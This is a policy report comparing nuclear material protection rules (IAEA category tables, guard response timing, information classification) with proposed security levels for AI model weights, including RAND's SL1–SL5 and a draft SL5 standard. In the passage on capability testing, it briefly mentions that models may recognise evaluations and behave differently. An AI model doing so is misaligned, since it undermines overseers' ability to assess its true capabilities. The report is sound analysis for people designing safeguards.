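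The American export rule was the closest of the three to section 110.44. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with unpublished weights). It exempted many transfers to companies from close allies and set security conditions for storing the weights abroad. Its requirements for data-centre operators that wanted standing approval to receive large numbers of AI chips drew on FedRAMP High, the standard the American government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

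The withdrawal shows that this route is fragile when it rests on one government's policy. The nuclear version has lasted partly because dozens of suppliers, including rivals, set the same condition, so no exporter loses much business by insisting on it. Even a durable export rule would not cover the copies that matter most, because the leading American developers train their models largely in the United States. Chips offer wider leverage because few countries can make the best ones and many want them, but a supplier can hardly attach conditions to chips that a rival makes for itself.

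Any of these laws could cite an international security baseline for AI, if one existed, but the drafters would have to decide whether to name a particular edition. The NRC's rule names one, so American exporters in 2026 still follow a text from 2011. Citing the latest edition would keep the law up to date with new attacks, but it would also let an international committee change companies' duties without their legislature ever seeing the new text. A workable compromise might be to name an edition and require the regulator to decide within a few months whether to adopt each new one.

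## Grading protection by type and quantity of nuclear material

An operator's security costs depend heavily on one table in INFCIRC/225, which sorts nuclear material into three categories. Category I needs the strongest protection. The IAEA did not change the table between Revision 4 (1999) and Revision 5, so a country that still follows Revision 4 uses the same numbers.

### The category table

The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints the table for American exporters. The figures in every row but the last are for unirradiated material, which has either never been in a reactor or gives off little radiation.

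| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
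| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from thorium or from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium | None | Normally here | None |

The uranium-235 figures exclude the weight of the other isotopes in the material. Uranium containing 5 kg of uranium-235 weighs 25 kg if it is enriched to 20 per cent, but less than 6 kg at 90 per cent. Amounts too small for Category III, and natural uranium in any amount, need only "prudent management practice", roughly the care a sensible owner takes of valuable property.

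The table ranks material by how hard it would be to make a nuclear explosive from it. Plutonium has a lower threshold than uranium-235 because a bomb needs less of it. Less enriched uranium contains more of the isotopes that hinder the chain reaction, so a bomb made from it needs more metal, and below 20 per cent enrichment the amount becomes impractical. A factory with hundreds of tonnes of fresh fuel for ordinary power stations therefore stays in Category III.

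The 20 per cent line also gives operators an incentive to switch to less dangerous fuel. If a research reactor holds 10 kg of uranium-235, the material is in Category I when the fuel is highly enriched but in Category II when it is enriched to 19.5 per cent, a common level for such reactors.

### What each category requires

Each higher category keeps the measures of the one below and adds more. Material in Category III, the lowest, should be kept in a limited access area, which only authorised people may enter. The operator should be able to detect and respond to intruders, but the IAEA's lead guide lists no measures for delaying them for this category.

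Operators should keep Category II material in a protected area inside the limited access area. A physical barrier with intruder alarms surrounds the protected area, and guards search people and vehicles at the entrance. Guards are on duty 24 hours a day, and someone is always in a central alarm station to check each alarm and call the response force.

For Category I, the operator adds an inner area within the protected area, and a strong room within that. Anyone working in the inner area should be under constant surveillance, for example through a rule that nobody goes in alone. At least once a year, the operator should hold an exercise in which a mock attack team tries to defeat the site's defences. The state should base its requirements for Category I on a design basis threat, even if it otherwise tells operators which measures to install.

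All these layers are meant to give guards time to stop a theft. Detection begins when a sensor or a person notices something, and it is complete only when someone has checked that the cause isn't harmless, such as a stray animal. Barriers and distance then delay the thieves. The response succeeds if armed guards reach the thieves before they get away.

Suppose thieves need 14 minutes to steal nuclear material: one to cut the outer fence, one to cross the yard, three to force the building's door, six to break into the strong room and three to carry the material off the site. The guards need one minute to check an alarm and nine to reach the thieves. If a sensor on the fence goes off as the cutting starts, the guards arrive with four minutes to spare. But if that sensor fails and the first alarm sounds as the thieves start breaking into the strong room, the thieves need only nine more minutes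 and the guards arrive a minute late. The five minutes spent getting past the fence, yard and door didn't help the guards because nobody knew the thieves were there.

An operator can improve a site by detecting thieves earlier, slowing them down more or moving the guards closer, and can time each step to see which helps most. The IAEA suggests judging the whole system by how well it protects the weakest route. This method works better against a single raid than against an employee who steals a few grams a week. To catch the employee, the operator has to notice that material is missing.

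### Two cases near the thresholds

A laboratory with 1.9 kg of unirradiated plutonium is in Category II. If it accepts another 100 g, an increase of about 5 per cent, it reaches 2 kg and moves into Category I, which requires an inner area, a strong room, constant surveillance and a yearly mock attack. The laboratory could have gone from 510 g to 1.9 kg, more than tripling its stock, without changing category. To stay in Category II, its managers may well refuse the extra 100 g or send some plutonium elsewhere first.

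The second case is a site with two buildings in one protected area, each containing 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each building alone is in Category II. But if thieves could take all 6 kg in a single attack, the operator should protect the material as Category I. The operator can keep the buildings in Category II by convincing the regulator that one attacker is unlikely to get both stocks. Each building would need its own protection system, with guards able to defend both, and different staff would have to control each building so that no insider could reach both stocks.

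Thieves could also combine different materials. In one method the IAEA describes, the operator divides the mass of each material by its Category I threshold and adds the results. If the total is one or more, the combined material is in Category I. A site with 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium has a total of 1/2 + 3/5 = 1.1, so it is in Category I even though each material alone would be in Category II.

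States can choose other methods. According to the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, operators in Britain add up each material across the whole site but categorise each one separately, and the highest category applies. Under this method and the thresholds in the IAEA's table, the two buildings would automatically be in Category I, while the site with the mixed stock would remain in Category II.

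The same problem can arise during transport. American regulators schedule shipments of Category II highly enriched uranium so that the total in transit at any time stays below the Category I threshold.

### Fuel that is dangerous to steal

Irradiation can both raise and lower a fuel's category. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is in Category III at most. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which typically makes up about 1 per cent of the spent fuel's weight. About 200 kg of spent fuel therefore contains 2 kg of plutonium, enough for Category I, and most stores hold far more spent fuel than that. The table still puts spent fuel in Category II because its radiation makes it dangerous to steal.

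States may make a similar one-step reduction for fuel that was in Category I or II before irradiation. The fuel must give off more than 1 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation) per hour at one metre without shielding. A person handling such fuel would begin to suffer serious health effects within an hour, and the drafters originally assumed that this would deter thieves.

That assumption fails for the suicidal attackers whom Revision 5 warns about. To stop them, the radiation would have to disable them before they finished. Horowitz (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security*, cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that found this would take about half an hour at 100 gray per hour, a hundred times the IAEA's level. At 1 gray per hour, thieves would probably get away first. In 2015 the NRC's staff proposed that only material giving off 50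 gray per hour should count as self-protecting, but the agency never finalised the rule.

Spent fuel becomes less radioactive with age. Stored fuel that was placed in a lower category because of its radioactivity may therefore eventually need the protection of a higher one, even if nothing else has changed.

### Grading protection against sabotage

The category table does not apply to sabotage, which tends to have different targets from theft. IAEA member states had not agreed on a table for sabotage when experts finished drafting Revision 5, so the recommendations leave each state to decide what level of harm is unacceptable.

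The state sets two thresholds for the radiological consequences of sabotage, one for "unacceptable" consequences and a higher one for "high" consequences. For each possible target, the operator estimates how much harm a radioactive release would do if sabotage succeeded, ignoring the site's defences. If the harm would be below the lower threshold, the operator only has to secure the safety equipment and control access to it. Between the thresholds, the state grades its requirements by the likely harm. Above the higher threshold, the operator has to identify "vital areas", which contain the equipment or material a saboteur would need to reach, and give them the strongest protection.

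The IAEA also offers a cruder method, which ranks reactors by the heat they produce. Those above 100 megawatts are in the top group, those between 2 and 100 megawatts in the middle, and smaller ones at the bottom. This method is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for a reactor's design or the number of people living nearby.

Saboteurs don't have to carry anything out, so they leave the guards less time than thieves do. In the earlier example, a saboteur would reach a target in the strong room after 11 minutes. Even with the fence alarm working, the guards' margin would fall from four minutes to one, plus however long the sabotage took.

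States set their own thresholds, so two countries can give identical reactors different levels of protection while both follow the guidance. The table for theft allows less variation.

### Criticisms of the table

Dissatisfaction with the table dates back to at least 1989, when the IAEA noted in that year's edition of INFCIRC/225 that several member states wanted a review "as soon as possible". One obstacle is that the Convention on physical protection contains a nearly identical table, so a thorough change would also mean amending that treaty.

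The laboratory with 1.9 kg of plutonium illustrates the complaint that a tiny change in quantity can cause a large jump in cost. A smoother scale would give operators less reason to hold stocks just below a threshold. However, some of the jump is unavoidable, because some protections, such as a strong room, are of little use unless built in full. Fixed thresholds also allow an operator, an inspector and a foreign supplier to weigh the same material and agree on its category.

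A more serious complaint is that the table does not account for chemical form or dilution. Borchardt (2009), then the NRC's most senior staff official, made this case to the agency's commissioners in *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking*. Under both American rules and the IAEA's table, more than 5 kg of highly enriched uranium is Category I whether it is pure metal or scattered through a railway wagon of contaminated soil. A thief might use the metal directly, but would have to haul away and process the soil.

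The NRC granted exemptions in such cases. Borchardt worried that new kinds of plant would need more exemptions than the staff could handle, and that the public often could not see the reasons for an exemption because those reasons involved sensitive or classified information. The table could also distort plant design. If diluting the material did not lower the security requirements, a company would build as small a plant as possible to save on security, even when a larger one working with diluted material might be cheaper overall.

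Borchardt conceded that the existing scheme was easy to use and protected every form of material sufficiently. The complaint was therefore about excessive cost and inconsistency. The IAEA already allows some flexibility. A state may take dilution into account if it first evaluates and documents the effect, and it may give minimal protection to waste from which nobody could practicably recover the material.

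American officials tried to grade material by more than type and quantity. Rivers and Bukharin (2013), in *Material Attractiveness and Categorization Activities at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, identified dilution as the main factor to add. Under the 2015 proposal by the commission's staff, as Horowitz describes it, a solid would count as "moderately dilute" if plutonium made up at least 1 per cent but less than 10 per cent of its weight. Ordinary Category I sites would need at least ten armed tactical responders inside the protected area at all times. Sites with moderately dilute material would need armed guards, but no minimum number, and would aim to delay thieves until the local police could recover the material.

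This is persuasive at the lower end of the range, where a thief would have to remove 200 kg to obtain 2 kg of plutonium. At 9 per cent, the load is about 22 kg, which one person could carry. The argument for weaker protection then depends on the police finding the thief before the chemical processing is finished. The evidence for a more detailed table may also be harder for outsiders to check. Borchardt's proposed thresholds, for instance, rested partly on a classified enclosure.

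The NRC has since looked for savings in another way. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would replace many prescribed measures with required results that operators could achieve in their own way. The agency expects the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

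### Why grading works for nuclear material

Nuclear material suits this kind of grading because it is physical and measurable. A thief has to reach it and carry it away, so walls and distance can give guards time to respond. A few numbers can express how useful the material would be in a bomb. RAND's levels for model weights have no such scale and are based on the attacker's capabilities instead.

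Weapons-usable material is also scarce. Making it takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, so a thief cannot easily get it elsewhere. Only a few sites hold Category I amounts, so a state can concentrate its best guards there.

Finally, stolen material is missing from the stock, so a stock check can reveal a theft that the alarms missed. This works best for sealed items that staff can count. It is less reliable at plants that process powders and liquids, where some material always sticks in the pipes and a small theft could be mistaken for a measurement error.

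## Grading protection for model weights

Unlike the nuclear table, which grades the material, RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop from stealing the weights. It leaves others to decide which models need which level.

### Attackers and levels

RAND's researchers began by listing 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or tricking an employee into revealing one. Others include bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, reading a computer's stray radio emissions, and sending soldiers to seize the building. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had no public evidence.

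They then asked experts how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. For most methods, the assumed target was an average technology company with only basic defences. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for states. A company whose security team has dealt only with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, reuses the five classes for research secrets and reprints their definitions. The table pairs each class with the level meant to stop it. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

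| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
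| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

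The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that only SL5 should stop. A developer aiming for SL4 is therefore assuming that its weights are not among any such state's few highest priorities.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest class of attacker. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. RAND presents its lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard, so a site could adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still be vulnerable to a state's hackers.

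A company cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. A well-defended server is little use if a researcher has left an old copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

The classes may also go out of date, because they measure attackers in people, time and money. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) describes criminals and state-backed hackers already using AI to carry out large parts of their attacks. If $10,000 buys an attack that once cost $1 million, a company will need tougher measures to stay at SL2, even though the definition of SL2 has not changed.

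### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve with existing products and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft and has 43 controls in ten families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, special chips and staff vetting. A developer with these in place should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

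The draft is an "overlay", meaning that it adds requirements to an existing catalogue, SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that already follows SP 800-53 can see at once what SL5 would add.

Like a Category I nuclear site, the design has nested areas. The outer area is a network with no connection to the internet. Its equipment sits in shielded, normally windowless rooms. People enter these rooms through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may be alone inside. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the machines that work directly with the weights. These machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt.

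This isolation would prevent a developer from selling online access to a model running on the network, because the public cannot reach any part of it. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models do AI research internally. Transfers too large for the speed limit have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list the practicality of such training as an open question, along with whether any encryption equipment could secure a long-distance link against a state.

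Two parts of the draft would need to change before governments could use it the way they use the nuclear guidance. Under the draft, each developer chooses the capability thresholds that determine which of its models need SL5, and its own security chief or site manager approves the secure rooms. In the nuclear system, the state sets the categories and a competent authority inspects the site.

The task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, an AI safety training programme. These trials may show how much the isolation slows research, which RAND's experts could only estimate.

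The task force is not alone in wanting to build on the NIST catalogue. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that their authors did not have AI training in mind. For example:

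- Conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In AI training, huge volumes of data move between chips inside it, often too fast for the usual tools to inspect.
- During a long training run, the system regularly saves "checkpoints" so that the run can restart after a fault. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the unfinished model, and existing standards do not do enough to protect it.
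- The systems that control and update the machines can reach the whole cluster, so a break-in there can spread widely.

The foundation recommends an overlay too, which it says fits NIST's work on control overlays for AI systems and on a cybersecurity profile for AI. An American catalogue is convenient for American companies, but other governments might prefer to start from an international standard such as ISO/IEC 27001, which the foundation also examined.

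### The levels developers have reached

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully meets SL3.

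Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair because many SL3 measures, such as software that prevents copying, are hard to judge from outside. According to Faisal, however, Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report puts sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company adds that no frontier developer meets that standard.

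The disagreement is therefore about whether the companies have reached SL3, and there is no sign that either has reached SL4. The findings became public through unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. A single level for a whole company may also hide large differences within it. RAND considered five settings separately: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and use on a customer's own machines. A company could, for example, be at SL3 in its training data centre and SL2 in its research office.

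### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

A limit on the speed of outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights, much as walls and distance delay a thief at a nuclear site. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

If the security team needs a day to notice unusual traffic and cut the connection, the thief will have finished long before then on the faster line, but will have only about 11 per cent of the file on the slower one.

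Whether a developer can work within such a limit depends on what data it has to send out. At about four characters per token, 10 megabits a second could carry roughly 300,000 tokens of plain text each second, enough for many written answers. It would be far too slow for large-scale video or for sharing a training run between data centres. This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

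Thieves could get around the limit by shrinking the file. If they stored each number in 4 bits instead of 16, a terabyte would become 250 gigabytes and take 2.3 days to copy at 10 megabits a second, though the model would probably lose some quality. The draft SL5 standard makes this harder by letting only approved code run near the weights. Thieves could also hide the copying in normal traffic, but if they used only 1 per cent of the line's capacity, a terabyte would take two and a half years, and the model would probably be outdated by then.

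A limit on network speed does not stop someone from walking out with the weights on a pocket-sized drive, so the site also needs searches and restrictions on devices. The limit is also weak for small models, since a 20-gigabyte model could leave in under four and a half hours at 10 megabits a second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and call for other controls where they are not.

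### Why a stock check misses the theft

Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would not reveal a theft. A developer therefore has to track every use of the weights, including who opened the file, which program read it and how much data left the machine. From SL2 upward, RAND's benchmarks require logs of sensitive interactions, and from SL4 they also require hardware protection for those logs. Without that protection, an intruder who controls the system might erase the evidence. According to RAND, most of the advanced hacking groups that persistently target an organisation go undiscovered for years. A developer might learn of a theft only when the model turns up elsewhere, or might never learn of it.

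Recovery has a similar problem. Police who seize a drive containing stolen weights cannot tell whether there is another copy in a different country, whereas police who find all 2 kg of a stolen batch of plutonium can weigh it and know that the thief has none left. A thief who offers to delete the file can't prove that no copies remain.

The nearest substitute for recovering stolen weights is for the developer to make copies useless in advance, by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on only a few points, and one was support for this approach, known as confidential computing. However, the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

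The technology for locking encrypted weights to approved hardware is not yet mature. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from a company called OPAQUE, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's main processor for some of this protection, and that chip makers do not promise that their products will withstand physical attack. The encryption keys also need protection. They are so small that limiting how fast data can leave would not prevent their theft, so they would have to stay inside the hardware.

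### Training compute as a measure

RAND's levels describe how strong protection is, but a regulator also needs a rule for deciding which level each model needs. This need is becoming practical, as an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights starting 1 January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, points out that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with set safeguards, while AI has no common measure of danger. The proposal would have NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months.

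The measure used to grade model weights has to reflect how the developer made the model, what it can do, or how easily a thief could get something similar elsewhere. Counting copies would not work as a replacement for kilograms, because a thief can do no more with two copies of a model than with one, whereas two kilograms of plutonium are more useful to a bomb-maker than one. A second copy does, however, give thieves another place to look.

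Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest equivalent to the mass of nuclear material in kilograms. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer knows the rough figure before training begins, so it can choose a suitable site. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

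"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take an eighth as many in two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover the same capability, which would bring in more and more companies.

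Compute is also a poor basis for grading distilled models, which developers train to imitate the answers of larger ones. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a large model and 10<sup>24</sup> on a small one distilled from it that is nearly as good at finding software flaws. The small model is below both legal thresholds, even though a thief might prefer it because it is easier to copy and cheaper to run. The regulator could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but then even a harmless translation model distilled from the large one would need the strongest protection.

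Rivals can distil a model too, by sending it many questions and training on the answers. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate the capabilities of its Claude models. HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* notes that an American national security memorandum singles out this kind of attack. Distillation does not require access to the weights, so even perfectly secure storage would not stop it. The developer has to detect and limit suspicious use of the service instead.

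Grading by training compute would also overprotect a model that has lost its lead. Because its training compute never changes, the model would stay in the top category even after anyone could download a better one.

### Tested capabilities and lead over open models

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly. Some developers already link capability tests to RAND's security levels. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Under this approach, the small model that finds software flaws would get nearly the same protection as its parent model, and the translation model would get much less.

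Model weights exist before anyone can finish testing them, so a developer needs to give them a provisional grade during training. RAND suggests that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

Testing a model's capabilities is less reliable than weighing nuclear material. Two inspectors who weigh the same plutonium should get the same answer, but two teams testing the same model may not, because the result depends on their skill, the time they spend and the tools they give the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It also records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company that sets its own thresholds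 can reasonably revise them as knowledge improves, but it can also move them to avoid an expensive security upgrade.

The third possible measure is a model's lead over openly available ones. A thief would gain little by stealing a closed model if an equally capable one could be downloaded for free. The American export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, used a version of this idea by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Under this measure, a model that lost its lead after eight months could move to a cheaper site. A distilled model would need strong protection only if it could still do something dangerous that open models could not.

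A model can fall behind on most tasks and still be the best at designing viruses, so lead would have to be assessed separately for each dangerous capability. Old weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, which the developer may still be using in newer models. Lead does not measure absolute danger. If open models were already good enough to help with a biological attack, a closed model with the same ability would be dangerous but have no lead, although guarding it would not remove the danger.

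A model's lead may also last only months, while an SL5 site takes years to build. So governments would do better to grade sites in advance and move models between them, as a nuclear operator builds a strong room before the plutonium arrives.

The three measures could work together. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the regulator requires an SL4 site because of that number alone. When training ends in March, tests show that the model can find and exploit serious software flaws, so it stays at the SL4 site. The developer distils two small models from it. One can still exploit the flaws and needs equally strong protection, with extra controls because its file is so small. The other only translates documents and can go to an ordinary data centre. In November another company publishes a model that does as well on the software tests, and the regulator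 allows the large model to move to an SL3 site after checking that its weights would not reveal valuable research.

The March tests matter most here, and the developer has a financial reason to hope for a low score, so the regulator would need to run the tests itself or appoint an independent tester.

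## What counts as sensitive nuclear information

Under Fundamental Principle L of the amended Convention on physical protection, states should require confidentiality for information whose unauthorised disclosure could compromise that protection. A site's security plan is one example, because it would show someone planning to steal plutonium where the material is, which barriers surround it and how long armed help takes to arrive.

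The IAEA's definition of sensitive information comes from No. 20, in the top tier of the Series. Information in any form, including software, is sensitive if someone could compromise nuclear security by revealing it, changing it, destroying it or preventing its use. The definition therefore covers what security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Integrity and availability matter because people and machines act on information. For example, a computer may use a calibration table to convert a sensor's raw signal into a temperature. If a saboteur alters the table, operators may damage the plant by responding correctly to a false reading, even though no information has leaked. An insider could add a name to the list of people allowed into a storage area. If the software that runs the cameras and alarms stops working, guards lose their warning of an intruder.

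Protecting one property of information, such as secrecy, can weaken another, such as availability. A locked safe hides a contingency plan from thieves, but it may also keep the plan from guards who need it during a raid. The IAEA's draft guide *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) advises putting integrity and availability ahead of secrecy where losing them would do more harm than disclosure.

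### The 2015 guide and its revision

The draft is meant to replace the IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (No. 23-G, 2015), an Implementing Guide. States had until 2 December 2024 to comment on an earlier version, titled *Information Security for Nuclear Security*. By September 2025 the draft had a new title and had reached step 12, where editors prepare it for publication. It was still at step 12 in February 2026, according to *NST070*, a web page where GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, tracks the revision. The IAEA does not appear to have published it since, so the 2015 guide remains the current edition.

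In comments that the IAEA (2025) compiled in May, a reviewer from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, objected to relying on the agency's joint glossary of safety and security terms for definitions, because the guidance committee had never approved it. The September draft still relies on that glossary.

Supporters of the revision think the 2015 guide treats information too much like nuclear material. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a conference paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author, describes the older approach as marking a document, putting it in a safe and assuming the secret is secure as long as the document stays there. But a thief can copy the document without removing it, or piece together its contents from other sources. The criticism is a little harsh, since the 2015 guide tells organisations to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information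 and warns about accumulations of information. But it covers these points briefly, and it bases its classification scheme only on the harm from disclosure.

The draft distinguishes information from an "information object", such as a document, film or computer file. Staff can label an object and restrict access to it, but they cannot label a fact mentioned in conversation, so an organisation has to rely largely on training to protect such facts.

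### From possible harm to a label

A government body, the competent authority for information security, sets the rules for classifying information and decides who applies them. Classifiers start with the harm that could follow if an adversary read an item, altered it or made it unavailable. They consider this from the adversary's point of view, because an attacker may find a weakness in safety control system settings that an operator thinks are of little value. The harm could extend well beyond the site that lost the information, since other plants may use the same equipment.

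The classifier then places the harm on the state's scale, which usually has a few levels. The IAEA's example has three, each with a long list of possible harms. The table gives some of these harms.

| Label | What an attacker could do with the information | Harm to relations between states | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Cause grave damage at a site or during transport | Raise international tensions or seriously damage relations between governments | Substantial damage to national finances or economic interests |
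| Confidential | Cause serious damage | Damage diplomatic relations | Substantially undermine the viability of major organisations |
| Restricted | Cause significant damage | Adversely affect diplomatic relations | Losses for individuals or companies |

Many states also have a "top secret" level, but civil nuclear organisations almost never use it.

The draft does not define "grave", "serious" or "significant", so two careful officials could label the same report differently. States can reduce this inconsistency by issuing a classification guide that covers common types of document, though someone still has to judge the unusual ones.

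The lists also include harms that have little to do with theft or sabotage. For example, an official could mark a document Restricted because its release would put the government at a disadvantage in commercial negotiations. A body that copied the whole scheme for AI could use it to hide an embarrassing inspection report that would not help a thief. It would be better to copy only the criteria that concern theft or sabotage.

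The usual labels also give little information about integrity and availability. Staff who see "Secret" on a file know not to show it to outsiders, but not how much it matters if someone changes it. One option in the draft is to give each property its own mark, such as Secret-C, Confidential-I and Restricted-A. The IAEA admits this may be too complicated for users, and suggests software could manage the detail behind a simpler display.

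A document can also carry handling limits, which the draft calls caveats. One is "not releasable to foreign nationals". Another lets only the originator decide who else receives the document. Under the 2015 guide, recipients may challenge a label but should not change it without the originator's permission. If staff know that information is sensitive but nobody has classified it yet, they should handle it cautiously.

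### Public facts and protected details

Annex II of the draft applies the method to 15 areas of nuclear security. States can make their own choices, but the examples show roughly where the IAEA expects the boundary to fall.

| Subject | Usually not sensitive | Usually kept confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | National security regulations | Some of the official guidance on how to meet them |
| Guards | That a guard force exists | How many are on each shift at a site, and their weapons |
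| Buildings | A map of the site's boundary | Drawings of storage areas and their protection |
| Emergency plans | That a plan exists | What the plan contains |
| Exercises | That an exercise took place | The scenario and the results |
| Missing material | A site's yearly total of unaccounted-for material | The amount that would set off an alarm at a particular facility |
| Transport containers | General design | How well they resist attack |

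Publishing the facts in the middle column may even help security. Operators often publicise that they have guards to reassure the public and deter attackers. The details in the right-hand column would mostly help an attacker, who could use them to decide how many people to bring, or how much material to take without setting off an alarm.

The boundary isn't always clear, even in the annex. One entry lists the existence and current capabilities of a guard force as not sensitive, while the next lists the same facts as confidential for individual sites. The distinction seems to be between saying that nuclear sites in general have armed guards and describing the guards at a particular site.

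The United States provides a recent example of the first row. Its nuclear security regulations are public, and in June 2026 the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) explained the requirements for facilities that do not generate power, such as research reactors. According to Govly (2026), which tracks American government notices, the public gets a redacted version of the guidance because it contains sensitive security information.

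### When harmless facts combine

Facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a supplier announces which fence sensor a nuclear plant has bought, the sensor's manual describes conditions in which it performs badly, and a planning application shows where the fence runs. An intruder with all three could work out a good place to cross.

The IAEA therefore advises authorities to consider what a collection would reveal as a whole, as well as what each item reveals. They may treat a set of ordinary documents as sensitive, or give a database of Restricted files a higher label than any single file. An attacker may also assemble a collection by asking different offices for one piece each. The agency recommends that each organisation route all requests for sensitive information through one central office, which can spot the pattern.

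This works only for information the organisation still controls. In the example, the plant cannot recall the supplier's announcement or the manual. StJohn-Green adds that large language models make such inferences easier, because they can quickly gather scattered public data about a facility's layout or operations and fill in missing context.

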